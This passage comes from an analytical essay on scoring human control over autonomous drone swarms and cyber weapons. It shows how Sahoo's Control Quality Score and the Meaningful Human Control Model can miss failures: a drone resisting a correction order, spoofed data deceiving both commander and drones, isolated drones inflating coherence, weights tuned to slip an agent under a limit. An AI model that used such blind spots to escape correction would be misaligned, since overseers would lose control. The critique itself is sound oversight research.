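| 0.4 to below 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only; the irreversibility budget is frozen |
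| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Drones hold position and protect themselves; every action needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Drones return to base, hold position or power down |

Any score below 0.6 also leads to a mandatory review after the incident.

The alerts are separate from these bands, and some come too late to warn the commander before a restriction. The lowest indicator sets the band, so any indicator below 0.6 restricts the drones, whatever its own alert threshold. The alerts for interpretation and coherence come at 0.7, which gives the commander advance notice. The alerts for corrections and beliefs come at the same time as the restriction, and the other two come after it. For example, if the longest tolerated time between synchronisations is 30 minutes, the drones lose permissions after 12 minutes and the commander gets the alert after 15.

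The mismatch is worse for the irreversibility budget. Suppose the commander sets a budget of 10 for a mission in which each strike uses 1. After four strikes, the indicator is 0.6 and the drones are still in the elevated monitoring band. The fifth strike lowers it to 0.5, which restricts the drones and freezes the budget. The commander cannot use the other half, so the indicator never falls to 0.3, the level that would trigger the alert.

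With a small budget, a single action can make the indicator skip bands. For example, a drone that has used 0.8 of a budget of 2 has an indicator of 0.6, so it is still free to act. One strike brings the total to 1.8 and the indicator to 0.1, which sends the drone straight to its safe state. It might then fly home mid-mission because it carried out its commander's order.

This indicator therefore does not measure control. If a commander understands the situation, orders five strikes and sees each order carried out correctly, the score falls even though the commander has lost no control over the drones. The commander can also raise the score by granting a larger budget. With five units spent, an increase from 10 to 30 lifts the indicator from 0.5 to 0.83 without changing how the drones behave. A limit on irreversible actions is a sensible safeguard, but it would work just as well outside the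 score, as a rule that makes the drones stop and ask.

For a swarm, Sahoo also sets a collective budget so that many small commitments can't add up unnoticed, but the formula for the indicator doesn't specify which budget to use. Suppose each of eight drones has a budget of 2, the swarm has a collective budget of 8, and each drone has spent 0.5. The indicator is 0.75 if calculated from the individual budgets, so the drones keep their permissions, but 0.5 if calculated from the collective budget, so they lose them.

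### Checking the river scenario

In Sahoo's story of the eight surveillance drones, the score passes through three of the five bands:

| Moment | Score | Response band |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the mission | 0.92 | Normal operations |
| Minute 23: three drones accept false sensor data | 0.64 | Elevated monitoring |
| Minute 28: one drone mostly ignores the order to disregard the target | 0.58 | Restricted autonomy |
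| First recovery | 0.71 | Elevated monitoring |
| Later recovery | 0.86 | Normal operations |

The first problem is that the target for corrections changes. At the start, the measured correction ratio is 0.92 and Sahoo enters 0.92 into the score, so by the formula the target must be 1. At minute 28, the ratio is 0.4 and Sahoo enters 0.67, so the target must be 0.6, since 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67.

Sahoo might have meant the target to depend on the size of the correction. The certification test described earlier requires a ratio of at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones. That would explain the 0.6, though an order to drop a target altogether looks more like a large correction. It would not explain a target of 1 at the start, because neither pass mark is 1. If the other indicators stay as they are, the possible targets give these results:

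| Target | Correction indicator at the start | Correction indicator at minute 28 | Score at minute 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| As in the scenario | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 is 0.40, the lowest value in the restricted band. At 0.39, the drones would need explicit approval for every action. The choice of target determines whether the swarm is just inside the restricted band or close to losing nearly all its freedom to act.

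The lower target also prevents the alert from triggering. The alert triggers when correction impact falls below 0.6, which with a target of 0.6 means a measured ratio below 0.36. At a ratio of 0.4, the drone fails the certification standard for even a moderate correction, but the commander's dashboard shows no problem with its response to corrections.

Sahoo writes that the score at minute 28 reflects a compound effect, but the score is the minimum of the indicators, so it cannot combine two weaknesses. The correction indicator is 0.67 and the score is 0.58, so another indicator must have set the score. It was probably epistemic alignment, since the drones have identified a target that the commander rejects. The drone's failure to follow the order is the most alarming event in the story, but it did not affect the score. If the drone had followed the order perfectly and the other indicators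 had stayed the same, the score would still have been 0.58. An average or a product of the indicators would reflect both weaknesses, though these methods also have faults.

It is also unclear how Sahoo gets one correction ratio from eight drones. The scenario uses the ratio of the drone that resisted. If the other seven had obeyed fully, the average across all eight would have been 0.93, higher than at the start of the mission. Using the lowest ratio is more cautious, but the formula does not require it.

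The score can recover to 0.86 only if every indicator is at least 0.86, so the drones can have used no more than 14% of their irreversibility budget by then. Because the drones cannot get back budget they have used, the remaining budget can have held the score at 0.71 earlier only if the commander granted more in between, and the story mentions no such decision.

Swarm coherence needs a similar check. With eight drones, it can take only nine values, and each lost drone lowers it by 0.125. At minute 23 the score is 0.64. Five coherent drones out of eight would give a coherence of 0.625 and limit the score to that, so coherence must be at least 0.75. The formula can therefore count at most two drones as incoherent, although three have accepted the false data. This is possible if a drone with false data is still following its last orders. But coherence then gives no warning until the false data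 changes what the drones do.

### Two readings that disappear in flight

The scenario gives a value for corrections whenever the story needs one. On a real mission, the software would often have nothing to calculate.

Interpretive alignment always has this problem, because it depends on written meanings that only the test before deployment provides. If the software carried over the test result, the indicator would stay at, say, 0.95 for the whole mission, even when an adversary manipulates the context and the drones start misreading orders. A drone that passed with 0.78 would spend every mission under elevated monitoring, however well it understood its orders that day.

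The alternative is to estimate the indicator live. Sahoo wants developers to record how the drone interprets each instruction, and an operator or a second program could compare these records with the intended meaning. An operator who checks every interpretation has less time for the mission, and Sahoo lists the operator's mental workload as a limitation of the framework. A second program could misread an instruction the same way the drone does. Either approach would also need an agreed way to measure the distance between two meanings, which Sahoo also does not specify.

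The correction ratio is undefined whenever the operator has no reason to correct anything, because the intended change is zero and the formula divides by it. The designer has to decide what value the software should use instead. If it keeps the last value, the score may depend on an order from an hour ago. If it enters 1, the absence of orders counts as perfect obedience. If it enters 0, the drones go into their safe state even though the operator was satisfied with them.

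Even when there is a correction, the cap at 1 hides overreactions. If an operator asks for a turn of 5 degrees and the drone turns 15, the ratio is 3, but the indicator is capped at 1. The drone gets the maximum score for a response that the operator didn't want and couldn't have predicted.

### Probes as a substitute

Sahoo makes up for the lack of corrections by having the governance software send each drone a probe at intervals, such as an order to turn a secondary sensor slightly or to report more often on an unimportant channel. The software then checks whether the drone made the adjustment correctly and promptly. The drone must not be able to tell probes from routine commands, because otherwise it could obey the probes and resist the orders that matter.

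Probes have two purposes. The first, a reasonable one, is to reveal when a drone may be in a different situation from the one on the operator's screen. If the drone's response to a probe does not match what the operator expects, the operator can learn of the discrepancy before a more important order goes wrong. Sahoo also expects probes to give early warning of belief resistance, assuming that a drone starts ignoring small corrections before it resists large ones.

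This assumption is much weaker, because a small turn of a secondary sensor does not conflict with anything the drone believes. A probe could involve a contested belief, for example by briefly moving the main camera off a suspected target, but it would no longer be harmless, because the drone might lose a real target.

Engineers have a similar problem with emergency valves. In a chemical plant, such a valve may stay open for years but must close at once when something goes wrong. A full test means shutting down the plant, so operators move the valve only part of the way in between. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, a guidance document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calculates how much this helps. If dangerous faults arise at a rate λ per year and the interval between tests is T years, a fault goes undetected for T/2 years on average. The probability that the valve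 fails when needed is then approximately

λ × T ÷ 2.

In the example, whose figures are illustrative, faults arise at a rate of 0.016 a year and a full test takes place every four years. The probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. Partial tests detect a stuck valve or a solenoid that fails to vent, and these faults account for 0.009 of the 0.016. They miss the other 0.007, which includes valves that move but do not close completely. With a partial test every three months, the probability becomes

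(0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.007 × 4 ÷ 2) = 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015.

The partial tests cut the risk by more than half. But even running them every hour would reduce it only to 0.014, because the faults they don't test for would remain. HSE points out that untested parts eventually account for most of the failure rate, however well operators test the rest.

A probe of a drone is a partial test in the same sense. It tests the radio link, the software that reads commands, and the sensor that has to move, but not whether the drone will give up a plan or a belief. More frequent probes would find a broken radio sooner but would do almost nothing to detect this second kind of failure. The equivalent of the full valve test is a substantial order, such as telling a drone to abandon its current target and return, and every such test takes mission time.

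Mixing probes with real corrections would make matters worse. If the software averages the last twenty ratios, and nineteen are 1s from probes that the drone obeyed and one is a 0.4 from a real order, the result is 0.97. To keep the indicator meaningful, a designer has to report the two separately, or at least never let a successful probe make up for a failed order. How often to send probes, and how many are needed for a reliable result, are statistical questions that arise for any live score.

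### When agreement hides a mistake

The river scenario depends on the commander doubting the false target. If the spoofed sensor data convinced the commander too, there would be no gap between the commander's confidence and the drones', so epistemic alignment would be 1. The commander would not order the drones to disregard the target, so there would be no failed correction. The score could therefore stay at 0.92 even though the adversary had deceived both the commander and the drones.

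This is a realistic danger because of automation bias, the tendency to adopt the conclusions of machines that are usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make significantly more automation bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If this holds for drone commanders, the indicator becomes less informative as the drones improve. A commander who has learned to trust the drones will report the same confidence level that they display, and the software will count this as evidence of control.

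The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct machine advice. A commander who dismisses a drone's accurate warning creates a large gap, and the score falls. The indicator measures only disagreement, so it doesn't distinguish a mistaken drone from a mistaken commander. Under Sahoo's rules, the drone must defer to the commander in either case, unless doing so would violate a built-in safety limit. Sahoo recognises that an operator can be mistaken or compromised, and relies on other parts of the framework to detect this.

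When disagreement persists, the governance software can carry out a "belief reset", which lowers the drone's confidence in the disputed point to a neutral value and lets the drone rebuild its view only from sources the operator has approved. This raises the score automatically. Suppose the drone was 90% confident and the commander 10%. The gap is 0.8, so if the largest tolerated gap is 1, the indicator is 0.2. If neutral means 50%, the reset cuts the gap to 0.4 and raises the indicator to 0.6. If this was the lowest indicator, the swarm moves from minimal autonomy to elevated monitoring before anyone has checked whether the drones now follow orders. If the drone was right about the target, the reset has also removed the only correct assessment.

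Sahoo's framework already requires drones to record which sensors and reports support each of their beliefs. This record could show that the commander and all eight drones rely on the same feed, in which case their agreement is no stronger evidence than the feed itself. But the formula for epistemic alignment doesn't use the record. A designer could use it to discount agreement based on only one source, or ask the commander to state a view before seeing the drones' assessment. Asking first would take some time, but it would at least make the commander's figure independent of the drones'.

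### Large swarms

In a swarm of eight drones, losing just two lowers the coherence indicator to 0.75 and triggers elevated monitoring. In a swarm of 100, 19 drones can stop responding and the indicator is still 0.81. If the other indicators are high, the swarm continues normal operations even though nobody can correct those 19 drones. The alert at 0.7 comes only when 31 drones have stopped responding, and the restriction only when more than 40 have.

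A share is the right measure of whether the swarm can still do its job, but for control, the number of unresponsive drones and what they carry matter more. One armed drone that ignores its commander may be unacceptable even where nineteen unarmed camera drones hovering in place might be tolerable. An indicator based on the worst drone, or on a count of unresponsive drones weighted by the harm they could do, would fit Sahoo's principle of the weakest part better than a share.

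When coherence falls too far, the governance software isolates the unresponsive drones by cutting their communication with the rest or confining them to an area. The remaining drones form a new swarm. Sahoo defines the indicator as a share of all agents but doesn't settle whether isolated drones still count in the denominator. If they don't, isolating the 19 drones raises coherence from 0.81 to 1, although all 19 are still in the air and out of control.

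### What the proposal gets right

Anyone can find these faults because Sahoo wrote down the formulas. Most official texts on human control offer nothing comparable to check, since nobody can recalculate a phrase such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls operationalising meaningful human control, as agents become more autonomous, a central challenge for governance. It cites Singapore's framework, which asks organisations to define points at which a person must approve an action, for example before irreversible steps or when an agent behaves unusually. Somebody still has to decide what counts as unusual. Sahoo proposes a definition and a number for each such decision, and a critic can show that a particular number is wrong.

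The framework also sets out who does each task. For corrections, developers have to build the monitoring, procurement agencies set the pass mark and run the test, and commanders watch the ratio during the mission. After a failure, reviewers can check whether the monitoring was faulty, the pass mark was too low or the commander was inattentive. This supports the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

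The response bands improve on a simple stop button. With only a stop button, the commander at minute 28 would have to choose between letting eight unreliable drones continue and losing sight of the river crossing. Commanders would hesitate to press it on weak evidence. Restricting the drones to reversible actions disrupts the mission much less, so it can happen earlier and on weaker evidence. A false alarm is then an inconvenience rather than the end of the mission. Sahoo acknowledges that adversaries may try to cause false alarms.

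The best part of the design may be that it restricts the agent from outside. The governance software removes a drone's access to certain tools instead of asking it to be more careful, so the drone can't reason its way around the limit. Experiments by Wu and colleagues show why an instruction may not be enough. When they cut off the models' reasoning early and made them answer, the models often continued to reason inside the answer, which could become up to ten times as long. Sahoo specifies removing tools only for scores below 0.4, although the drones in the scenario already lose permissions at 0.58. A designer would need to remove tools from 0.6 downwards for the restricted band to have any effect.

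External enforcement still depends on someone classifying every action correctly in advance. Turning a camera is mechanically reversible, but if a boat crosses the river while the camera points elsewhere, turning it back will not recover the missed footage. How irreversible an action is therefore depends on the situation as well as the tool, and a fixed list will get some actions wrong. The enforcement software could work without the Control Quality Score, however. It could respond just as well to a missed synchronisation, a single failed order or a commander's decision, so a designer could keep the software and replace all six indicators.

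## Putting indicators on one scale and weighting them

A designer who replaces all six of Sahoo's indicators still needs a way to combine percentages with seconds. Normalisation affects how much each indicator counts, just as the weights do, so it is more than a technicality.

### Three conversions, three winners

The standard guide to this arithmetic is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, produced it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries. The same methods work for drones. Three of the handbook's conversions are plausible candidates for a control score:

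min-max = (reading − lowest reading) ÷ (highest reading − lowest reading)

standard score = (reading − mean) ÷ standard deviation

distance to target = reading ÷ target

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their mean. Designers can cap the distance to target at 1, as Sahoo does for corrections, so that a drone gets no credit for exceeding the target.

Suppose a designer compares four drones on the share of corrections they obey and on their time margin, the seconds left over when a correction takes effect. The targets are 100% and 12 seconds. Each score is the plain average of the two converted readings:

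| Drone | Corrections obeyed | Time margin | Min-max | Standard scores | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 8 s | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| B | 76% | 25 s | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| C | 95% | 5 s | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| D | 78% | 12 s | 0.23 | −0.48 | 0.89 |

Drone A wins with min-max and B with standard scores. D is last with both, but wins with distance to target.

Every column uses equal weights, but the normalization method changes how many percentage points of obedience a second of margin is worth. With min-max, a second is worth one point because the readings span 20 points and 20 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviations, 9.3 points and 7.6 seconds, makes a second worth 1.2 points and puts B just ahead of A. With distance to target, a second is worth 8.3 points, but only up to the twelfth second. B's other 13 seconds add nothing to its score, and D beats it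 by obeying slightly more often.

Min-max and standard scores also make each drone's score depend on the other drones. If B lands, A's min-max score rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and D's rises from 0.23 to 0.50, which puts D ahead of C even though none of the remaining drones has changed its behaviour. A more dangerous problem is that neither kind of score changes if all four drones start obeying 30 percentage points fewer corrections.

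A designer can take the lowest and highest values from the drones' whole history instead of from the current group. But a new extreme then changes the scale, and the OECD points out that earlier scores must be recalculated to remain comparable. The recalculation might move a drone's score from an hour ago into a different response band.

Fixed limits avoid these problems, so they suit a live score best. Somebody has to choose the limits and keep to them, which did not happen with the correction target in Sahoo's river scenario. Dividing by a target also requires a scale with a true zero. The OECD shows this with an index of temperature and humidity that divides each country's figures by the highest. From one year to the next, a country's score rises slightly if temperatures are in Celsius but falls slightly in Fahrenheit. Ratings have the same problem. An operator's midpoint rating of the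 drones' reliability becomes 4/7 = 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, but 3/6 = 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Where weights come from

Most composite indices give all their indicators the same weight. The OECD warns that this can hide the lack of any evidence for the weights. Equal weighting can also produce an unintended imbalance. If a designer averages three indicators of the operator's attention and one of the drone's compliance with commands, attention gets 75% of the weight.

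Designers can also ask experts to set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators and the designer averages the points. The OECD considers this workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators. Experts may give points to whatever needs fixing most urgently instead of what matters most, so a panel that meets a week after a radio failure might overvalue the radio link. A Delphi panel works in rounds. The experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

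In the analytic hierarchy process, an expert compares indicators in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose an expert considers obedience three times as important as attention, and attention twice as important as fresh status reports. To be consistent, the expert must also consider obedience six times as important as fresh reports. The weights are then 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111. If the expert says four times instead of six, the method calculates a compromise of 0.625, 0.238 and 0.137. It also measures how inconsistent the answers are. Here the result is about 0.02, below the usual limit of 0.1, so a designer would accept the weights. This check only measures whether the answers roughly agree with one another, so an expert could pass it and still be wrong about which indicators matter.

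Statistical methods derive weights from the data. Factor analysis, for example, groups indicators that rise and fall together and bases the weights on what they share. The OECD stresses that such weights correct for overlap and do not measure importance. This makes them a poor choice for measuring human control. An emergency stop that nearly always works would get very little weight, because its readings hardly vary and are unrelated to those of the other indicators.

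Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest possible score. This prevents governments from complaining about unfair weights, but in the OECD's example Finland, the United States and Sweden all get full marks. Under this method, a drone that often ignores orders but reports its status every minute would get extra weight for its reports.

The OECD compared several weighting methods on eight indicators of technological achievement in 23 countries. The indicator for universities had 13% of the weight with equal weighting and 25% with the analytic hierarchy process. Switching to the analytic hierarchy process moved South Korea from fifth place to second and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh. Finland came first with every method. The choice of method matters most for countries with uneven results, and it would matter in a similar way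 for a drone with one serious weakness.

### A large weight can have little influence

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how large a gain in one indicator offsets a loss in the other. If obedience has a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.3, a gain of 0.2 on attention offsets a loss of 0.1 on obedience. Most people instead read a weight as the indicator's importance, meaning how much it affects the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that an indicator's weight and its importance can be very different.

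They measure an indicator's influence as the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if the indicator could be held constant. When the relationship is a straight line, this equals R², the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. For an index with two indicators, the influence of the first is

R₁² = (w₁σ₁ + ρw₂σ₂)² ÷ (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2ρw₁w₂σ₁σ₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between the indicators.

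Suppose a control score gives equal weight to obedience and fresh status reports. The drone's obedience varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The freshness of its reports varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The influence of each then depends on how they are correlated:

| Correlation between the two | Influence of obedience | Influence of fresh reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
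| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

If obedience and the freshness of reports are uncorrelated, freshness accounts for 94% of the variation in the score. With a correlation of 0.5, the score follows obedience more closely, but mainly because obedience tends to rise and fall with freshness. (When indicators are correlated, their influences need not add up to 1.) The correlation might be negative if operators who take the time to get an order carried out let status reports lapse. At −0.25, the score is uncorrelated with obedience, even though obedience has half the weight.

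If the indicators are uncorrelated, weights of 0.8 for obedience and 0.2 for freshness would make them equally influential. A designer should be careful with this correction because it relies on how much the readings vary on ordinary days, and an indicator that barely moves for months may be the one that matters in an emergency. If obedience collapses from 0.9 to 0, the equally weighted score falls by 0.45, however little influence obedience had before, because the weight determines the size of the fall. R² shows which indicator has accounted for most of the movement an operator has seen in the score.

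Published indices also have weights that don't match their indicators' influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment 11% of the weight and income per person 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that their influence was almost equal. The indicators were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but one accounted for about two thirds of the variation and the other for no more than a tenth. Changing the weights wouldn't have fixed the problem in four of the five indices the researchers tested, because no set of positive weights would have given the indicators their stated importance.

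### The Meaningful Human Control Model

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, apply a weighted average directly to human control. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that a state authorises and that then chooses its own targets and actions, without a person approving each attack in real time. Their Meaningful Human Control Model rates such a weapon on five dimensions:

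| Dimension | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | No documented analysis of its behaviour before deployment | Analysis covers all the conditions of its deployment |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state cannot tell how it selects targets | The state can list all possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | No way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
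| Time | 0.10 | Actions are irreversible as soon as they become visible | Hours or more to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | An outside body can review complete logs |

Some dimensions also have a description for 0.5. Override gets 0.5 if the abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, such as a classified link. If public reports don't cover a dimension, scorers use the lower description.

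These descriptions serve as the normalisation step, and they leave room for the same disagreements. Scorers are supposed to interpolate between them but have no formula for doing so. If two hours is enough for full marks on Time, a 12-minute window scores 0.1 on a linear scale but would score much higher on one that gives more credit for the first few minutes.

A weapon's total must reach a threshold that depends on its target:

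threshold = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R).

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With π = 0.85 and R = 15, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. For targets that are certainly civilian, such as hospitals, it is 0.98.

The formula describes a hypothetical borderline weapon that scores 1 − 1/R, or 0.93, on Override and π on everything else. It makes sense to demand more control when civilians are at greater risk, but there is no evident reason why an 85% chance that a target is civilian should require a score of exactly 0.85 for log quality. A ratio of 15 between advantage and harm also doesn't correspond to any particular kind of abort command. Nayak and colleagues present the threshold as a design choice and note that no court has adopted an R of 15.

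### What can be traded for an abort command

The weights determine how much of a gain in one indicator offsets a loss in another. A loss of 0.10 on Override lowers the total by 0.03, which a gain of 0.12 on Understand or Predict, or 0.30 on Time or Audit, would offset. If the abort command becomes dependent on an unreliable link, Override falls from 1 to 0.5 and the total drops by 0.15. Better analysis before deployment can restore all of it by raising Understand from 0.4 to 1. Better logs can also restore part of it, although reviewing logs after an attack can't stop that attack.

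Raising a dimension never lowers the total, and Nayak and colleagues conclude from this that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total". But the property means only that a state gains nothing by making one dimension worse and leaving the others alone. It doesn't prevent a gain in one dimension from making up for a loss in another.

The paper's own footnote contains a counterexample. A weapon with an Override score of 0.60 and full marks elsewhere gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.875, although the borderline weapon scores 0.93 on Override. A worse case is a weapon that scores 0 on Time and 1 on everything else, which gets 0.90 and also passes. Its operator has an abort command that always works, but sees each action too late to use it.

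The footnote therefore requires a separate check of each dimension against the borderline weapon. This check would catch both weapons, and it makes the total unnecessary for deciding which weapons pass, because any weapon that meets all five minimums also reaches the threshold. But the paper's proposed treaty text uses only the total. It would release a state from responsibility for harm if the weapon's total exceeded the threshold at deployment and the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A state could satisfy the first condition with either weapon. Rules that allow no compensation would close this gap.

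### How much the weights matter

To test the weights, Nayak and colleagues varied the weight of Override from 0.15 to 0.45 and adjusted the others in proportion. With π = 0.85, the threshold stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. This looks reassuring, but the weapon's total changes too. For the weapon with 0.60 on Override and full marks elsewhere, the result depends on the weight:

| Weight of Override | Weapon's total | Threshold | Result |
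|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.940 | 0.863 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.880 | 0.875 | Pass |
| 0.32 | 0.872 | 0.877 | Fail |
| 0.45 | 0.820 | 0.888 | Fail |

A change of 0.02 in one weight is enough to reverse the verdict.

The paper's main finding doesn't depend on the weights. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, and every one scored below the borderline weapon on all five dimensions. They also scored a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system. Its lowest score on any dimension was 0.85, and the highest for any real operation was 0.70, so it ranks first under any weights.

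The order of the cases can change with the weights, contrary to the paper's claim that it does not depend on them at all. At the chosen weights, NotPetya, which spread through Ukrainian tax software in 2017 and caused around $10 billion in damage, scores 0.230, just below the 0.233 for WhisperGate, which attacked Ukrainian organisations in 2022. If Override has a weight of 0.45, NotPetya scores higher, with 0.242 to WhisperGate's 0.215.

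Nayak and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative. They give Override the largest because the EU's AI Act and the Red Cross emphasise the ability to stop a system. They also cite a study by Verdiesen and Dignum, in which panels discussing autonomous weapons most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as important values. The study supports including these dimensions, and perhaps putting Override first, but it cannot establish whether Override's weight should be 0.30 or 0.32. Nayak and colleagues found no published survey that would settle this. They designed a two-round panel of 8 to 15 experts, combining Delphi with the analytic hierarchy process, but have not run it.

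### Who should set the weights

The planned panel would draw its members from humanitarian law, AI governance, and military or computer emergency teams. Its members can judge how reliable an abort channel is or what a log needs to contain. Whether better logs can make up for a less reliable abort command is a different kind of question, because the answer determines how much risk civilians bear. The OECD calls weights value judgements and argues that, for an index combining economic, social and environmental goals, the right "experts" on the balance between them are ordinary voters.

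That principle is harder to apply to weapons because the people a cyber weapon harms, such as patients in a hospital that loses power, usually don't vote in the state that deploys it. The panel's design reserves no places for hospitals, utilities or others who might be harmed.

For civilian agents, the users often set the weights themselves. Trumpler and colleagues calculate their autonomy score as

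w₁ × share of tasks the agent created itself + w₂ × share of tasks it completed without consulting anyone,

with weights that add up to 1 and depend on the context. If an agent created 90% of its tasks and completed 40% without consultation, its score is 0.80 with w₁ = 0.8 and 0.50 with w₁ = 0.2. A company with an internal limit of 0.6 could bring the agent under it by changing the weights. Flexible weights are reasonable when a company wants to understand its own agents. When the score decides what an agent may do, someone other than the people who benefit should set the weights, and should do so before seeing the results.

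It also helps to ask people about situations instead of numbers, because few can say whether Audit deserves a weight of 0.10 or 0.15. They can more easily say which of two weapons they would rather see deployed, one with excellent logs and an unreliable abort command or one with poor logs and a reliable abort command. Conjoint analysis, a market research method that the OECD also describes, infers the exchange rates between indicators from such choices. If people reject every weapon that nobody can stop, however good its logs, no weighted average can represent their view.

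### Counting the same thing twice

Weights can also be misleading when indicators overlap. If two indicators measure the same thing, the real weight of that thing is the sum of their weights. In the scores for the eleven cyber operations, Understand is 0.05 higher than Predict in ten cases and 0.03 higher in the other. In practice, they act as a single dimension with a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for Override. An improvement of 0.06 in whatever they both measure offsets a loss of 0.10 on Override.

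The effect is visible in R², the measure of influence that Paruolo and colleagues use. Calculated from the eleven published sets of scores, R² is 0.90 for Understand and 0.78 for Override. The Override figure depends heavily on Volt Typhoon, a long-running Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure that has the highest score on every dimension. Without it, R² is 0.91 for Understand but only 0.19 for Override. Ten cases are a small sample, but among them Override, the dimension with the largest weight, has little relation to the ranking.

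Two indicators can measure different things even when they are highly correlated, so a high correlation does not prove that one is redundant. In an OECD example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 across countries in 2003, yet they arguably describe different steps in adopting technology. Similarly, programmers can understand every line of a computer worm and still be unable to predict which networks it will reach. Understand and Predict may have similar scores because the scorers relied on the same public reports for both. In that case, the scorers need better evidence on each.

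If they do measure the same thing, a designer could merge them into one dimension with a weight of 0.25, then scale all the weights up so that they add to 1 again. Override would then have a weight of 0.40. The weapon with an Override score of 0.60 and full marks on every other dimension would score 0.84, below the threshold of 0.88, and fail.

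## Averages, products and the weakest indicator: ways of combining

Merging Understand and Predict changes the weights, but the total is still a sum, so it still allows compensation. A designer who wants to limit this has to change the aggregation rule itself. For n indicators on a scale from 0 to 1, all with equal weight, the four simplest rules are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

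product = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on any indicator makes up for a loss of 0.1 on any other. With the geometric mean and the product, ratios matter instead of differences, so doubling one indicator makes up for halving another, and nothing can make up for a 0. With the minimum, no gain on the other indicators makes up for a loss on the lowest one.

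### The river scenario under four rules

Sahoo gives all six readings for four moments of the river scenario. Minute 33 comes just after the commander has reset the beliefs of the drone that resisted. The lower half of the table applies each rule to the same readings and looks up the result in Sahoo's response bands:

| | Start | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
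| Correction impact | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Epistemic alignment | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Irreversibility remaining | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synchronisation freshness | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Swarm coherence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 0.97 Normal | 0.87 Normal | 0.78 Elevated | 0.87 Normal |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.97 Normal | 0.86 Normal | 0.77 Elevated | 0.87 Normal |
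| **Product** | 0.81 Normal | 0.40 Restricted | 0.20 Minimal | 0.42 Restricted |
| **Minimum** | 0.92 Normal | 0.64 Elevated | 0.58 Restricted | 0.71 Elevated |

At minute 28, under either mean, the drones continue with closer monitoring; under the minimum, they can no longer take irreversible actions; and under the product, they need approval for every action. At minute 23, when three drones have just accepted the false sensor data, the swarm stays in normal operations under both means. The separate alert for epistemic alignment would not warn the commander either, because it triggers only below 0.6.

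The swarm coherence reading, still 1.00 at minute 28, looks wrong because one of the eight drones is mostly not following an order. Counted strictly, coherence is 7/8, or 0.875. Using this value lowers the arithmetic mean to 0.76 and leaves the minimum at 0.58, but it lowers the product to 0.18, which sends all eight drones into their safe state.

The comparison is a little unfair to the product, because Sahoo chose the bands for use with the minimum. A product shrinks with each added indicator. Six indicators at 0.9 give 0.53, and twelve give 0.28, even though each is still 0.9. With six indicators, the geometric mean corrects for this by taking the sixth root of the product, so the two rules always rank swarms in the same order. Limits of 0.8 and 0.6 on the geometric mean are equivalent to limits of 0.26 and 0.047 on the product. With these limits, the product also puts the swarm under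 elevated monitoring at minute 28.

No such adjustment reconciles the arithmetic mean with the minimum, because the two can rank swarms differently. A swarm with one indicator at 0.5 and five at 1 has a higher mean (0.92) but a lower minimum than a swarm with all six at 0.7.

### How far one indicator can fall

The differences between the rules are clearest when one indicator falls and the other five stay at 1:

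| Failing indicator | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
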